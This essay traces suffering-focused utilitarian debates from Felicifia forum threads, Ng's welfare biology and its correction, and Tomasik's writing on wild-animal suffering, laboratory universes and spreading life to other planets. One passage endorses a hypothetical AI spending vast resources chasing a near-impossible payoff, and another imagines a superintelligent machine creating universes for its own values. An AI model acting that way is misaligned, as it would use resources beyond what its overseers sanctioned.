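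Pearce thought the intensity of suffering should come first. He wrote that no number of pinpricks "will ever amount to a state of agony". If he was right and a krill never feels anything worse than a pinprick, the suffering of one elephant could matter more than that of all the krill in the sea.

Stafforini replied with an argument in small steps. For any bad experience, enough instances of some slightly milder experience are worse than one instance of the original. Suppose that a hundred such steps lead from agony down to a pinprick, and that ten experiences at each level are always worse than one at the level above. Then ten experiences just below agony are worse than one agony, a hundred at the next level down are worse still, and anyone who accepts every step has to accept that 10¹⁰⁰ pinpricks are worse than the agony.

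Pearce compared the difference to the change water undergoes somewhere between 99 and 101 degrees Celsius, however much water there is at 99. He conceded that he couldn't turn the analogy into a rigorous argument. Stafforini said that nobody finds such a boundary in their own experience. If there were one, a single pain just beyond it would be worse than any number of pains just short of it, even if the two kinds were almost indistinguishable.

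Other members defended the boundary. Federico Stafforini suggested placing it at the point where a person in pain cares only about ending the pain, even more than about staying alive. Kilwala said he would choose a hundred years of extremely good life over millions of mildly pleasant years. He wondered whether a single scale of real numbers was the right tool, and suggested ranking outcomes on two scales, using the second only to break ties on the first.

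DanielLC found a missing premise in Stafforini's argument. To get from ten experiences to a hundred, Stafforini has to assume that if one thing is worse than another, ten of the first are also worse than ten of the second. Someone could deny this by saying that the badness of pinpricks levels off as they accumulate. But DanielLC showed that a world could then be good as a whole even if every life in it was not worth living. That is harder to believe than Stafforini's conclusion, so although the gap is real, it does little to help Pearce.

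Three years later, Tomasik (2013) returned to the subject in *Am I NLU or NU?*, the post that became his essay on negative utilitarianism. He asked whether he was a negative-leaning utilitarian or a strict negative utilitarian. The post listed the beliefs about nausea, hell and degrees of pain that the later essay discusses, as well as the belief that badness grows in proportion to how long an experience lasts and how many minds have it. Tomasik refused to give up this last belief. He was more willing to doubt whether happiness has any positive value, since he wouldn't have minded never existing.

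The other members tried to show that Tomasik must have some exchange rate. Hedonic Treader argued that neurons fire at finite rates, so the badness of pain must be finite. Tomasik replied that how fast a neuron fires doesn't settle how much its firing matters, and that people have to assign the numbers themselves. Arepo offered Tomasik a thousand years of bliss for a picosecond in hell. Afterwards he could choose oblivion, or accept another picosecond for as many years of bliss as he liked. If Tomasik accepted even once, Arepo argued, they would only be disagreeing about the rate. Tomasik said that a picosecond is too short for a brain to experience anything. He would also refuse a fraction of a second, whereas Hedonic Treader would have worked "really hard" for such an opportunity.

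CosmicPariah thought many people would accept a day in hell in exchange for a thousand years of heaven, and hoped that Tomasik wouldn't impose his choice on them. Tomasik had already made the opposite complaint, that if civilization builds enormous computing power and some of it ends up running hells, people like him will suffer in a bargain they would have refused. Hedonic Treader answered that stopping civilization's expansion would take lives and pleasures from people who wanted them. Asking each person what they would accept doesn't resolve the disagreement, because everyone would be subject to the same future.

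Hedonic Treader also put numbers on the case for optimism. The argument assumed a 10 percent chance that somebody invents a pleasure one-tenth as intense as agony, and that people then enjoy it thousands of times for each instance of agony. At a thousand times, the expected pleasure is 0.1 × 0.1 × 1,000 = 10 units for each unit of agony, which is more than enough for a classical utilitarian. But at Tomasik's exchange rate of a million to one, people would have to enjoy the pleasure 100 million times to balance each instance of agony, so he would not accept this case without an argument for a different rate.

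A year later, an anonymous friend of Tomasik's called the choice of rate "ultimately arbitrary" in *Utilitarian Exchange Rates* (2014), published on Essays on Reducing Suffering. The friend was still drawn to using the rate one applies in one's own life. Tomasik and Hedonic Treader had already done that and reached opposite answers.

### Like-minded company

Felicifia's members could discuss conclusions that would have ended the conversation almost anywhere else. When a pseudonymous member, Arepo, discussed wiping out the biosphere, others asked whether it would reduce suffering instead of criticizing Arepo. Someone new to utilitarianism could propose an organization and get a reply from the person whose essay had suggested it. Members disagreed more sharply than the shared label "utilitarian" suggests about insects, pinpricks and whether happiness could make up for torture. Shulman later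 wrote one of the main replies to Tomasik's pessimism about the future.

Participants rarely had to defend the assumptions they shared. Nobody in these threads argued that wild nature has intrinsic value, or that a person's duties end with the harm they cause, so Tomasik had to bring in such views from other websites. Nobody spoke as an ecologist either, though much depended on how populations would respond to losing their predators. A newcomer could also defer too quickly, as when spindoctor withdrew a reasonable doubt about whether concern for wild animals would survive. Arepo was confident that it would, but had offered no evidence about anyone except utilitarians.

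LessWrong opened in 2009 and grew out of Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog posts on rationality and artificial intelligence. It shared some readers and many ideas with Felicifia. A few months before it opened, Tomasik used Yudkowsky's slogan "Shut up and multiply" to describe utilitarianism in his interview with The Hoover Hog. But he was more willing than Yudkowsky to act on the results of such calculations.

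Yudkowsky had described "Pascal's Mugging", in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it outweighs every other consideration. He wanted to keep a rational mind from falling for this. Tomasik said that one should hand over the money if a sufficiently accurate calculation favoured doing so. He knew of a similar case from Nick Tarleton, in which an AI spends vast resources looking for a magic button that would create huge amounts of happiness. Shulman had agreed with Tarleton and added that such an AI might try appealing to "Dark Lords of the Matrix", beings outside our universe with unlimited computing power. Tomasik sided with the AI because he thought the stakes were too high to ignore, even though the search would almost certainly fail.

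The user who started the LessWrong discussion of Felicifia recommended it because utilitarianism seemed to be a common theme on LessWrong too. Another reader was pleased that Felicifia had a section on the future, which included a thread on whether the best charity was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Yudkowsky had co-founded. In December 2012 Tomasik wrote in spindoctor's thread that LessWrong's readers might be more important to persuade than most people, because they were more likely to influence AI, though he found some of them "extremely stubborn".

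## The argument that suffering predominates in nature, 1995–2009

On Felicifia, Arepo expected that the lives of most wild animals are bad on balance. Fifteen years earlier, Yew-Kwang Ng, a welfare economist at Monash University in Australia, had tried to prove this in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995). The paper called for a science of how animals' lives feel to the animals themselves, since biologists had mostly asked how well animals survive and breed. In the Reducing Suffering interview *Yew-Kwang Ng on Wild-Animal Suffering*, he rated the paper's potential for reducing suffering above that of all his work in economics combined.

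Ng defines an animal's welfare as its enjoyment minus its suffering. On a graph of how good or bad the animal feels over time, its welfare is the area above the neutral line minus the area below it. He puts all feelings on one scale of intensity and duration, so a classical utilitarian could use his totals unchanged, though a negative-leaning utilitarian would first want to give the suffering more weight.

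Only animals with feelings have welfare, and Ng looks for them among species whose behaviour is flexible. Brains use a lot of energy, so if genes fixed an animal's every response, consciousness would use energy without changing what the animal did, and natural selection would remove it. Ng says many biologists accept that birds and mammals are flexible, but he calls the case of invertebrates and lower vertebrates debatable. He also warns that a rigid habit doesn't prove an animal lacks consciousness. A goose will continue the motion of rolling an egg towards her nest after someone has taken the egg away, but Ng had caught himself pushing in his car's choke just after seeing that it was already in.

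### Why failure should hurt

Ng's first argument is mostly arithmetic. In a stable population, each mother leaves on average one daughter that survives to breed. A bullfrog lays 6,000 to 20,000 eggs at a time and a scallop two million, so nearly all the young must die before they can breed, most of them from starvation or predators. Ng finds it hard to imagine that such a life holds more enjoyment than suffering. But the largest numbers in his table belong to scallops and oysters, which, by his own test, may not feel anything. Birds and mammals, his clearer cases, have far smaller broods, such as the four to six eggs a starling lays.

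Ng illustrated the problem with an adult that has ten young, of which three survive. If a survivor's life is worth +2 and a life cut short is worth −1, the brood's total is 6 − 7 = −1. If the adult had five young and two survived, the total would be 4 − 3 = +1. He therefore hoped that scientists might one day lower animals' birth rates, and his equations suggested that this need not reduce their numbers in the long run. He advised against trying this soon because nobody understood ecosystems well enough.

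His second argument was meant to rely less on imagination. An animal needs a reason to eat rather than starve, but the difference between a large pleasure and a small one could provide it, as in Pearce's gradients of bliss. Ng argues that natural selection produced suffering as well because strong feelings use up energy and tissue, and each extra unit of feeling uses more than the last. Suppose an animal has 100 units of resources, and the strength of a feeling is the square root of the resources used on it. Using all 100 on pleasure creates a gap of 10 between success and failure. Using 50 on pleasure at success and 50 on pain at failure creates a gap of about 7 + 7 = 14, which motivates the animal more with the same resources.

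In most species, failures greatly outnumber successes. Let *n* be the number of animals that fail to breed for each one that succeeds, *E* the enjoyment of a success, *S* the suffering of a failure, and *C*ᴱ and *C*ˢ what each costs to produce. Ng assumes that natural selection makes *E* + *S* as large as possible for a fixed total cost *C*ᴱ + *nC*ˢ. At the best point,

*n* × *E*′(*C*ᴱ) = *S*′(*C*ˢ),

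where *E*′ and *S*′ are the extra feeling that one more unit of resources would produce. Because the species pays for suffering *n* times over, each failure suffers less than each success enjoys. Ng was surprised by this and called it a kind of fairness between species. He then argued from a diagram that the many smaller sufferings still add up to more than the few larger enjoyments, so that *nS* > *E*. He named this result the Buddhist Premise, and admitted that it was controversial and that its conditions needed more scrutiny.

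### The error in the proof

The last step was wrong. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, showed that the result depends on how quickly the returns diminish. Suppose eight animals fail for each one that succeeds, and that feeling grows as some power of its cost:

| Feeling produced by cost *C* | Enjoyment of each success | Total suffering compared with total enjoyment |
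|---|---|---|
| *C* to the power ¼ | 2 times the suffering of each failure | 4 times as much suffering |
| *C* to the power ½ | 8 times | equal |
| *C* to the power ¾ | 512 times | 64 times as much enjoyment |

Returns diminish in all three rows, as Ng assumed in 1995, and the last row uses Groff and Ng's own counterexample. Their corrected theorem needs a stronger assumption. Returns must diminish so fast that even the square of the function is concave, meaning that the square rises ever more slowly.

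Nobody knows whether real nervous systems meet that condition. Groff and Ng think a logarithmic curve may be the most plausible, because people's perception of length and their reported satisfaction with their income roughly follow one. With that curve, animals that can devote many resources to feeling experience net suffering, while those with few experience net enjoyment. Insects could therefore experience net enjoyment, although Groff and Ng caution that feelings may also take fewer resources to produce in a small body.

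They conclude that the theory gives no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to predominate, and that writers on wild animals should become less pessimistic. Ng's observation that most young animals die early is still true, and common sense suggests that dying young usually makes for a bad life. But the corrected model weakens that inference, since it predicts that failure hurts less in species where it is more common. The model may also be wrong about why feelings evolved. If they evolved mainly to focus an animal's attention, for example, the ratio of failures to successes would matter less.

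### Tomasik's essay

Tomasik first published "The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering" on his website in July 2009, under the name Alan Dawrst. According to an article about the essay on Kris Yotam's wiki, his influences included Ng, and his thinking developed through correspondence with Oscar Horta in 2008. The Center on Long-Term Risk's current web copy of the essay dates from May 2020. Its Spanish translation, *La importancia del sufrimiento de los animales salvajes*, preserves a much earlier text. The translation is undated, but it cites nothing published after 2009 and still credits Tomasik's other essays to Dawrst.

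In that early text, Tomasik first estimates that there are about 24 billion livestock and 100 million laboratory animals, compared with perhaps 100 billion wild land mammals, up to a trillion each of reptiles and amphibians, and between 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ insects. He had not yet added a figure for fish. He argues that animal advocates can't ignore so many wild animals when they suffer as badly as farm animals do.

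Tomasik describes the suffering of wild animals in detail. A lioness may take five or six minutes to suffocate a zebra. Birds with salmonellosis shiver, lose weight and sometimes go blind before they die. In an ice storm, a bird's feet can freeze to its branch. Daily life is also hard, because wild animals have to find food and shelter while watching for predators. The most numerous animals probably have the worst lives, since small birds and mammals that reach adulthood live only one to three years, and an adult horn fly lives only two to four weeks. Tomasik writes that he would rather not exist than be born an insect.

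For every animal that reaches adulthood, many more die before reaching it. Biologists call a species r-selected if it produces very many young, most of which die soon after birth or hatching. Tomasik gives the same clutch sizes as Ng, from the same page of a 1979 textbook, and quotes Ng's theorem in support, so his essay is not independent evidence for Ng's conclusion. When Groff and Ng published their correction, Tomasik added a note to the web copy of his essay saying that he hadn't looked into the issue in depth.

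Tomasik knew that insects might not feel anything, so he multiplied the number of animals by the probability that they can suffer. If that probability is only 1 percent, 10¹⁸ insects count as 10¹⁶ sufferers, or roughly 400,000 for every animal on a farm. Even if each insect's suffering mattered only a hundred-thousandth as much as a farm animal's, the insects would still count for about four times as much in total. He accepted that the argument is weaker if small nervous systems produce fainter feelings.

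This calculation shows how important insects might be, but not whether their lives are bad, because a 1 percent chance of sentience reduces their expected happiness and expected suffering by the same factor. To conclude that suffering predominates, Tomasik also needs the claim about short lives and painful deaths.

### A brood of ten thousand

In a hypothetical example, a pair of frogs has two offspring that survive to breed and 10,000 that die young. Each survivor has 1,000 contented days. Of the others, *N* become conscious before they die, and each of these has one contented day, followed by a death as bad as *D* contented days are good. The brood's total welfare, measured in contented days, is 2,000 + *N* × (1 − *D*). The formula omits the deaths of the two survivors, which would change the totals below by at most 20.

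| Young that are conscious when they die | Mild death (*D* = 0.5) | Bad death (*D* = 2) | Very bad death (*D* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent (100) | +2,050 | +1,900 | +1,100 |
| 10 percent (1,000) | +2,500 | +1,000 | −7,000 |
| 50 percent (5,000) | +4,500 | −3,000 | −43,000 |

Large broods multiply the value of a short life, whether that value is positive or negative. If death is mild enough, earlier sentience makes the total better. *D* also includes an exchange rate, since it is the number of good days that make up for a death. If a tadpole's death were as bad as the hour of agony that Ann set against ten contented years, *D* would be 3,650, and the brood's total would be far below zero even if only 1 percent of the young ever felt anything.

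The early text has no section on when young animals become conscious, but Tomasik had added one by the time of the journal version, *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering* (Tomasik, 2015). He relies mainly on a 2005 report by the European Food Safety Authority, which suggests that animals developing in eggs may become aware before hatching, whereas mammals probably don't until they breathe air. The authority recommends protecting fish and amphibians once they can feed independently, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy. Young striped bass start hunting tiny crustaceans a few days after they hatch. Some unhatched skinks respond to a simulated predator by hatching within seconds and sprinting an average of 40 centimetres.

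None of this proves that the animals are conscious. An escape that vibration triggers automatically is the kind of fixed response that Ng thought an animal could make without feeling anything. Tomasik concludes in the journal that a "nontrivial fraction" of the young may be conscious when they die, and in the web copy he calls the fraction "significant". Either word could describe 10 percent or 50 percent, and with *D* = 2 that difference determines whether the frogs' brood has a good or a bad total.

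### Can anyone know the balance?

Critics of the argument can point out that dying is short compared with living. A zebra that lives for twenty years and sleeps eight hours a day has about seven million waking minutes. If these are mildly pleasant on average, six minutes of suffocation would have to be more than a million times as intense to cancel them out. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy, Tomasik says he would give up several years of life to avoid the average death in the wild, which shows how he weighs dying against living but doesn't settle how much the zebra's life was worth.

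His case doesn't depend on zebras, and he allows that animals living longer than about three years may be exceptions. An insect that lives for three weeks lives about 500 hours, so an hour of dying would cancel out the rest of its life if that hour were about 500 times as painful as the rest was pleasant. For a larva that lived two days, about 50 times would be enough.

This makes the argument strongest for the animals whose feelings we understand least. Tomasik's vivid examples are mostly mammals and birds, while the numbers come from insects and copepods (tiny crustaceans). He recognizes the bias and asks readers to picture ants and tiny fish instead of lions and gazelles. But without the mammals, readers have little sense of what dying is like for these animals. He also says much less about what animals enjoy than about what they suffer. In one of his examples, bats went hungry when mosquitoes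 were scarce. A full account would have to include the bats' pleasure when they hunted well, as well as whatever the mosquitoes felt.

Natural selection should limit misery during life, because constant stress uses up energy and a traumatized animal copes badly. Tomasik thinks this limit disappears once death is certain, because the animal's feelings can no longer affect how many offspring it has. That is a reason to think death could be unbearable, but not that it usually is, because selection would not favor making it worse either. In the web copy he adds that the body's natural painkillers may dull some deaths, but that many prey animals keep struggling and screaming.

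One objection is that animals would kill themselves if life in the wild were so bad. Tomasik replies that most animals probably don't understand death, and that natural selection favours a will to live whether or not life is pleasant. If most of the pain comes from dying, an early death wouldn't spare them much. He also suggests that battery hens might be better off killing themselves, and asks why suicides aren't more common on factory farms if animals end lives that aren't worth living. These points defeat the objection, but they aren't evidence that wild animals' lives are bad.

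A reader commenting on Groff's blog post *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019) pointed out that saying suffering "predominates" often includes a judgement about how much it matters, even though whether suffering is more common than enjoyment sounds like a factual question. Ng had tried to separate the facts from the value judgement. He compared himself to an engineer who works out whether a bridge would stand and leaves others to decide whether to build it. His comparison works only if everyone accepts his single scale for pleasure and pain, and people who weigh the two differently would not.

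Ng replied to doubts about measurement that archaeologists and cosmologists also study things they can't measure precisely. He suggested testing what animals will work for, tracking chemical signs of stress and pain, and watching for repetitive, abnormal behaviour. Groff and Ng are more cautious, noting that preferences usually give only a ranking, and that an outward sign may reflect how an animal responds to its wellbeing without showing how good or bad it feels. They add that dopamine is tied more closely to motivation and serotonin to mood, so pleasure has no single chemical measure. The 2025 encyclopedia article *Welfare biology* still lists using demographic and ecological data to evaluate welfare as a suggested direction for research.

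Tomasik wrote that many wild animals have dreadful experiences, whether or not suffering outweighs happiness in nature. That is enough to make a strict negative utilitarian oppose creating more wild animals, but a classical utilitarian would still need to know which is greater.

### From today's animals to tomorrow's humans

Tomasik didn't want readers to rearrange ecosystems. He quotes Peter Singer, who said in 1973 that trying to stop lions from eating gazelles would probably cause more suffering than it prevented. In the early text, Tomasik calls this a valid point and agrees that activists shouldn't campaign to remove predators. But people already change nature whenever they spray crops or build car parks, and he thinks they should consider the animals when they do. Faster-acting insecticides might give vast numbers of insects a less painful death. Destroying a habitat might even be kind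 if it kept animals from being born there into bad lives.

Tomasik cites a study by Matthew Clarke and Ng as an example of how to weigh such choices. They used population models and welfare economics to assess a cull of starving kangaroos on an Australian army base. Tomasik calls their analysis crude, but thinks it shows that this kind of work can lead to useful conclusions.

The essay's largest claim is that suffering in nature today, though tragic, "pales by comparison" with the good or harm that humanity's technologically advanced descendants could do. They might spread wildlife to other planets by terraforming, or by directed panspermia, the deliberate sending of seeds of life into space. Tomasik concludes that the top priority should be to make sure people use their power to prevent wild-animal suffering rather than multiply it, which for the time being meant persuading others to care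 about it.

The Spanish translation already contains this whole argument, so he was making it in 2009 or soon afterwards. Other parts of the essay changed more:

| | Spanish translation (text from about 2009) | Journal article (2015) | Web copy (May 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there more suffering than happiness in nature? | Not obvious; needs research | Probably | Probably, though Tomasik calls his view somewhat controversial |
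| How might people multiply it? | Terraforming, panspermia, universes made in laboratories | Terraforming, panspermia, simulated animals | As in the journal |
| What does the abstract recommend? | Putting the future use of human power first | Research, advocacy, and thinking twice before spreading ecosystems | As in the translation |

Tomasik thus prioritized the future before he was willing to say in the essay that suffering outweighs happiness in nature. He was similarly cautious in the title of another early version, *The Predominance of Wild-Animal Suffering over Happiness: An Open Problem*, and in his 2010 pamphlet, which lists the balance between suffering and happiness among the questions for research. But he already leaned towards pessimism. He had quoted Ng's theorem without disputing it, and Groff and Ng cite the "Open Problem" version as claiming that suffering probably exceeds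 enjoyment.

He became more careful about how to campaign. In the early text he accepted that talking about wild animals might put people off helping farm animals, the worry Gee Joe later raised on Felicifia. But he argued that wild animals mattered so much more that setting back the rest of the movement would be no great loss if it was never going to include them. He dropped that argument from the later versions and advised starting with receptive groups such as philosophers and transhumanists.

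Tomasik's early text lists progress in artificial intelligence and nanotechnology among the things that might eventually help wild animals. By 2015, he was warning that faster progress in artificial intelligence could bring other risks of suffering, and that it might be better to wait until people had the wisdom and institutions to prevent its misuse.

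## Spreading life to other planets and universes, 2006–2014

Tomasik's essay on wild animals dealt mostly with nature as it is, but warned that people might copy it elsewhere. By October 2008 he had already worked on the possibility that physicists might create universes in a laboratory, which The Hoover Hog asked him about in an interview that month. By 2014 he had also written about sending microbes to lifeless planets and about terraforming. In all these cases people would bring new animals into existence, so they could prevent the suffering by not going ahead, without disturbing an existing ecosystem.

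### Universes made in a laboratory

Tomasik's essay on laboratory universes, on his website Reducing Suffering, lists no original publication date. He probably wrote the first version between 2006 and 2008, because several of the articles he relies on came out in 2006 and the interview shows that he had the main argument by October 2008. The current version quotes a book from 2017.

The physics comes from the theory of inflation, which holds that the early universe doubled in size again and again in a tiny fraction of a second. Ordinary matter thins out as space expands, but the energy that drives inflation keeps the same density, so a region that doubles in width holds eight times as much of it. The energy of gravity, which physicists count as negative, offsets the gain. Andrei Linde, one of the theory's founders, wrote that a milligram of matter in this state might be enough to start the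 process.

One success might create infinitely many universes because, in many versions of the theory, inflation never stops everywhere at once. Some patches of space stop inflating and become universes like ours, while the space around them keeps growing and produces more patches. Alan Guth, another founder of the theory, wrote that the number of these "pocket universes" grows exponentially on time scales as short as 10⁻³⁷ seconds. He expected a universe made in a laboratory to begin an endless series of its own.

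Nobody knows how to create a universe in a laboratory. In 1987 Alan Guth and Edward Farhi found that, on plausible assumptions, experimenters would need to start with a singularity, a point where the density becomes infinite, though quantum effects might remove this requirement. In 2006 Nobuyuki Sakai and colleagues proposed starting with a magnetic monopole, a heavy particle that would have a north or a south pole but not both. Physicists have never found a monopole, and their accelerators are too weak to make one.

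Even a successful experiment would be of little use. From outside, the new universe would look like a microscopic black hole that soon disappeared, and its makers couldn't visit it, draw energy from it or see what happened inside. Tomasik thought people might create one anyway because the idea is so fascinating. He added that a very intelligent machine might create universes to have more of whatever it valued.

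### Infinite suffering and infinite happiness

According to the theory, chance sets the starting conditions of each universe, so in an infinite series, anything with a fixed probability above zero happens infinitely often. Infinity alone would not guarantee every kind of universe, just as the odd numbers go on forever without including 2. If an event has a probability *p* in any one universe, the probability that it happens in none of *n* independent universes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. For example, if only one universe in a million contains animals that can suffer, the chance of finding none in ten million universes is about 1 in 22,000. Tomasik concluded that creating a laboratory universe would mean infinitely many repetitions of the Holocaust.

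It would also mean infinite happiness, as Tomasik acknowledged in the interview. A classical utilitarian can't subtract one infinite total from another, and has to compare happiness and suffering in some other way, such as by their balance in a typical universe. Tomasik expected that balance to be bad because he thought simple animals, such as fish or invertebrates, probably evolve on many more planets than intelligent beings do, and most of them die young. His argument depends on the claim that such short lives are bad on balance.

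The moral arguments in his essay mostly don't rely on the comparison. He argues that people who say "never again" about the Holocaust shouldn't cause it to happen again in other universes. He imagines a woman in one of them asking God why she is being burned to death, and wonders what her makers could answer. He also appeals to the principle that good ends don't justify terrible means, and to the view that creating a miserable life is worse than failing to create a happy one.

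These arguments, if sound, have wide implications. The victims' suffering would be a foreseen side effect of the project, not a means to other people's happiness. A strict ban on acts that lead to some terrible suffering might also rule out having children, since a long enough line of descendants will probably include someone who dies in agony. When the science writer Zeeya Merali asked Eduardo Guendelman, a physicist who works on laboratory universes, about the ethics of making one, he too compared the decision to that of parents, who know that a child's life will contain pain as well as joy. Parents can comfort a child, however, whereas Merali doubts that physicists who made a universe in an accelerator could control what happened inside it (*What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, an extract from her book in Popular Science).

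Tomasik feared that the people making the decision would have had fairly happy lives and so would underestimate how bad pain can be. He asked about a hundred people on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks, whether they would favour creating laboratory universes. Thirty-seven said yes and 62 said no. With so few answers, the margin of error is about ten percentage points even if the site's users are typical of the public, and Tomasik called for further surveys. Even a clear majority against the idea wouldn't prevent it, because a single willing laboratory would be enough.

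### Universes that reproduce

Tomasik (2009), in *Creating New Universes*, a post on Felicifia, considered whether an earlier civilization might have made our own universe. Pearce had suggested to him a variation on Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. If civilizations can make universes, at least one of these statements should be true:

- Almost all civilizations die out before they can do it.
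- Almost all the survivors don't want to.
- Universes that form naturally far outnumber the artificial ones.
- A civilization almost certainly made our universe.

Tomasik thought Guth's figures suggested that natural universes would outnumber artificial ones. But if civilizations could make universes in some other way, the artificial ones might be more common, and he saw a "potentially tragic" parallel with evolution. If one universe in a hundred contained a civilization that liked making universes, and each such civilization made a thousand, every generation would be ten times as large as the last, even if most of the inhabitants wished they had never been born. The universes would multiply regardless of how anyone felt, as animals that have thousands of young can.

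The parallel is incomplete, because natural selection also needs offspring to inherit their parents' traits. The physicist Lee Smolin has proposed that black holes produce new universes whose physical constants resemble those of the old one. In his essay, Tomasik calls the theory physically unrealistic, since information apparently can't pass through a black hole, but he suggests giving it a probability of perhaps 0.1 percent. Without inheritance, universes could still multiply regardless of the welfare inside them, but they wouldn't become better at multiplying over time.

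### Can anyone add to infinity?

Carl Shulman questioned whether making universes would matter. If infinitely many already exist, there is infinite suffering and happiness whatever anyone does. People could affect only the measure, meaning the share of an infinite collection that is of a given kind, as when we say that half of all whole numbers are even. Physicists don't agree on how to measure universes. Shulman pointed out that, on some accounts, new laboratory universes would leave the measure unchanged or affect it less than other actions could.

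Tomasik agreed that nothing would change if the universes were like squares on an infinite chessboard, since adding squares leaves an identical board. But he thought they might be more like bubbles. Suppose there is one bubble above every whole number, and then a second is added above every multiple of 25. The first hundred numbers then have 104 bubbles instead of 100. It seems natural to say there are more bubbles than before, although mathematicians would say that both infinite collections are the same size.

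The example works because numbers have a usual order. Someone who counted the same bubbles in a different order could get a different percentage, and there may be no natural order in which to count universes. Guth's figures are another difficulty for Tomasik. If natural universes multiply on a timescale of 10⁻³⁷ seconds, laboratory universes will always be a vanishingly small share of the total. They may still contain vast numbers of sufferers, so the dispute is partly about whether shares or absolute numbers matter. Tomasik acknowledged that he might change his mind if the idea of counting individual universes turned out to be confused. He also hoped that people who weren't focused on suffering would believe Shulman, because they would then have less reason to make universes.

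### A duty to spread life

Sending microbes to another planet requires far less speculative physics. In 1973 Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested that aliens might have started life on Earth this way. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Tomasik (2014) retells their reasoning. Bacteria might survive a journey frozen to near absolute zero, though mice or people probably wouldn't, and a rocket moving at a thousandth of the speed of light could travel 100,000 light years in 100 million years. Crick and Orgel saw an ethical problem mainly if the target planet already had life. They advised against sending anything until scientists knew more about that risk, but seemed to favour the idea if we turned out to be alone in the galaxy.

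Michael Mautner, a chemist at Virginia Commonwealth University, considers spreading life beyond Earth a duty. In *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, Mautner (2009) bases this duty on what he calls biotic ethics, which values life for its own sake, and in particular the cycles in which genes and proteins reproduce each other. "Panbiotic ethics" adds the aim of filling the galaxy with as much life as possible. According to the Prindle Institute (2019), Mautner wants to act because life on Earth won't survive forever, and he would send microbes only to places where life could not yet have evolved.

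Mautner measures the amount of life in kilogram-years. If *m*(*t*) is the mass of living matter at time *t*, the quantity to maximize is

∫ *m*(*t*) d*t*,

the total mass added up over all future time. A billion kilograms of living matter that lasts a billion years scores 10¹⁸ kilogram-years, whether it consists of pond scum or of fish that starve soon after hatching. Mautner does say that the quality of life matters and that people may wish to maximize conscious life. But the formula gives no weight to quality, and maximizing conscious life is exactly what Tomasik feared.

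Mautner supports his ethics by asking what the purpose of life is. All organisms behave as if they were trying to survive and reproduce, so he infers that people should help life do so. Tomasik objects that "the purpose of life" can mean either what living things collectively tend to bring about or what a person has reason to aim at. The fact that genes spread doesn't give anyone a reason to help them.

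This removes one argument for panbiotic ethics, but people can value life without it. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Greening the Universe* summarizes a case by Andrea Owe in which living beings get part of their value from the webs of life they belong to. According to Centauri Dreams' *The Ethics of Directed Panspermia*, the assumption that life is good in itself is almost universal. People who assume this may accept that seeded planets would contain suffering and still want to seed them.

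How much suffering a mission would cause depends on what happens before animals evolve. On Earth, animals evolved about three billion years after the first microbes. Even Crick and Orgel's slow rockets could cross the galaxy thirty times in that period. If a spacefaring civilization survives, its members could reach the seeded planets long before animals evolved there and decide what to do with the planets. A capsule of microbes therefore makes the most difference if civilization dies out or loses interest in space, which is also when Mautner's insurance against the end of life would be most useful. People who share his values and people who share Tomasik's can agree on this and still draw opposite conclusions about whether to send the microbes.

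### Why oppose spreading nature first?

Terraforming could bring animals to a planet much sooner, because settlers would change the air and temperature themselves and introduce species in stages, from hardy microbes to plants and perhaps animals. Tomasik cites a 2011 review by Martyn Fogg, who says that terraforming has slowly become more respectable but that a Mars with animals is still a distant prospect. Even without animals, a thicker atmosphere would help block cosmic rays, make flying easier and reduce the need for pressure suits. Someone who worried only about animals could accept thicker air and plants on Mars but object to releasing insects or fish.

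Tomasik recommended opposing the spread of nature partly because it seemed more practical than reforming nature on Earth. He stated the recommendation in the title of another essay, "Applied Welfare Biology and Why Wild-Animal Advocates Should Focus on Not Spreading Nature". Reducing Suffering's *Ideas for volunteering to reduce wild animal suffering* refers volunteers to that essay for research topics. In the essay, Tomasik explains that studies of which policies help wild animals often favour destroying habitat, and that this can conflict with international peace and with the values of people who think nature should be left alone. Advocates who oppose terraforming avoid much of that conflict, because they don't have to call for destroying habitat and some environmentalists already want to leave Mars as it is.

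Tomasik wrote *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?* in April 2014, using parts of a conference paper he never finished. The text has since changed, and the May 2018 copy quotes Claudius Gros in support of the Genesis Project, a plan for seeding planets that Gros published in 2016. Tomasik asks future settlers to consider why anyone good would create so much cruelty, a question theologians ask about God. He took the issue to a wider audience in May 2014 with *Why Vegans Should Care About Suffering in Nature* (Tomasik, 2014), which included not spreading wildlife to other planets among the ways to reduce suffering.

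### The case in later space ethics

Philosophers who write about space have mostly objected to terraforming for other reasons. Some want to protect Mars for scientific study, and others think that alien life or untouched landscapes have value in themselves. The suffering of future animals entered the academic debate mainly after the early essays were written. O'Brien (2022), in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation*, argues that a seeding mission would probably do more harm than good, and that those who sent it couldn't fulfil their duties to the animals that evolved. Sivula (2025), in *Essays in space ethics*, a dissertation at the University of Turku, examines directed panspermia at length and says that it could be humanity's largest biological effect on the cosmos.

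*The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, a more recent manuscript, tries to make the case without Tomasik's most disputed premise, that nature contains more suffering than pleasure. The manuscript is unsigned and names no journal. Its author acknowledges using a version of ChatGPT from August 2025, so it dates from that month or later. It concerns "planetary ecosynthesis", which means making a planet habitable by giving it a biosphere. The author names Tomasik's 2015 journal article as the earliest work to raise the concern about animals, although Tomasik had published the same worry by about 2009. According to the author, Tomasik and the others who developed the case assumed that suffering predominates in nature. The manuscript is meant to persuade people who reject that assumption or are unsure of it.

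The essay first considers an objection that often comes up in conversation, that if it would be wrong to bring wild animals to Mars because their lives are so hard, it would be right to wipe them out on Earth. It answers that a couple can refuse to conceive a child they intend to abandon without thinking that anyone should kill orphans. Most people distinguish between creating a being and killing one that already exists. Tomasik can't rely on that distinction so easily, because on his utilitarian view, preventing a fish from being born into a bad life is equally good on either planet. He accepted that destroying a habitat might sometimes be kind.

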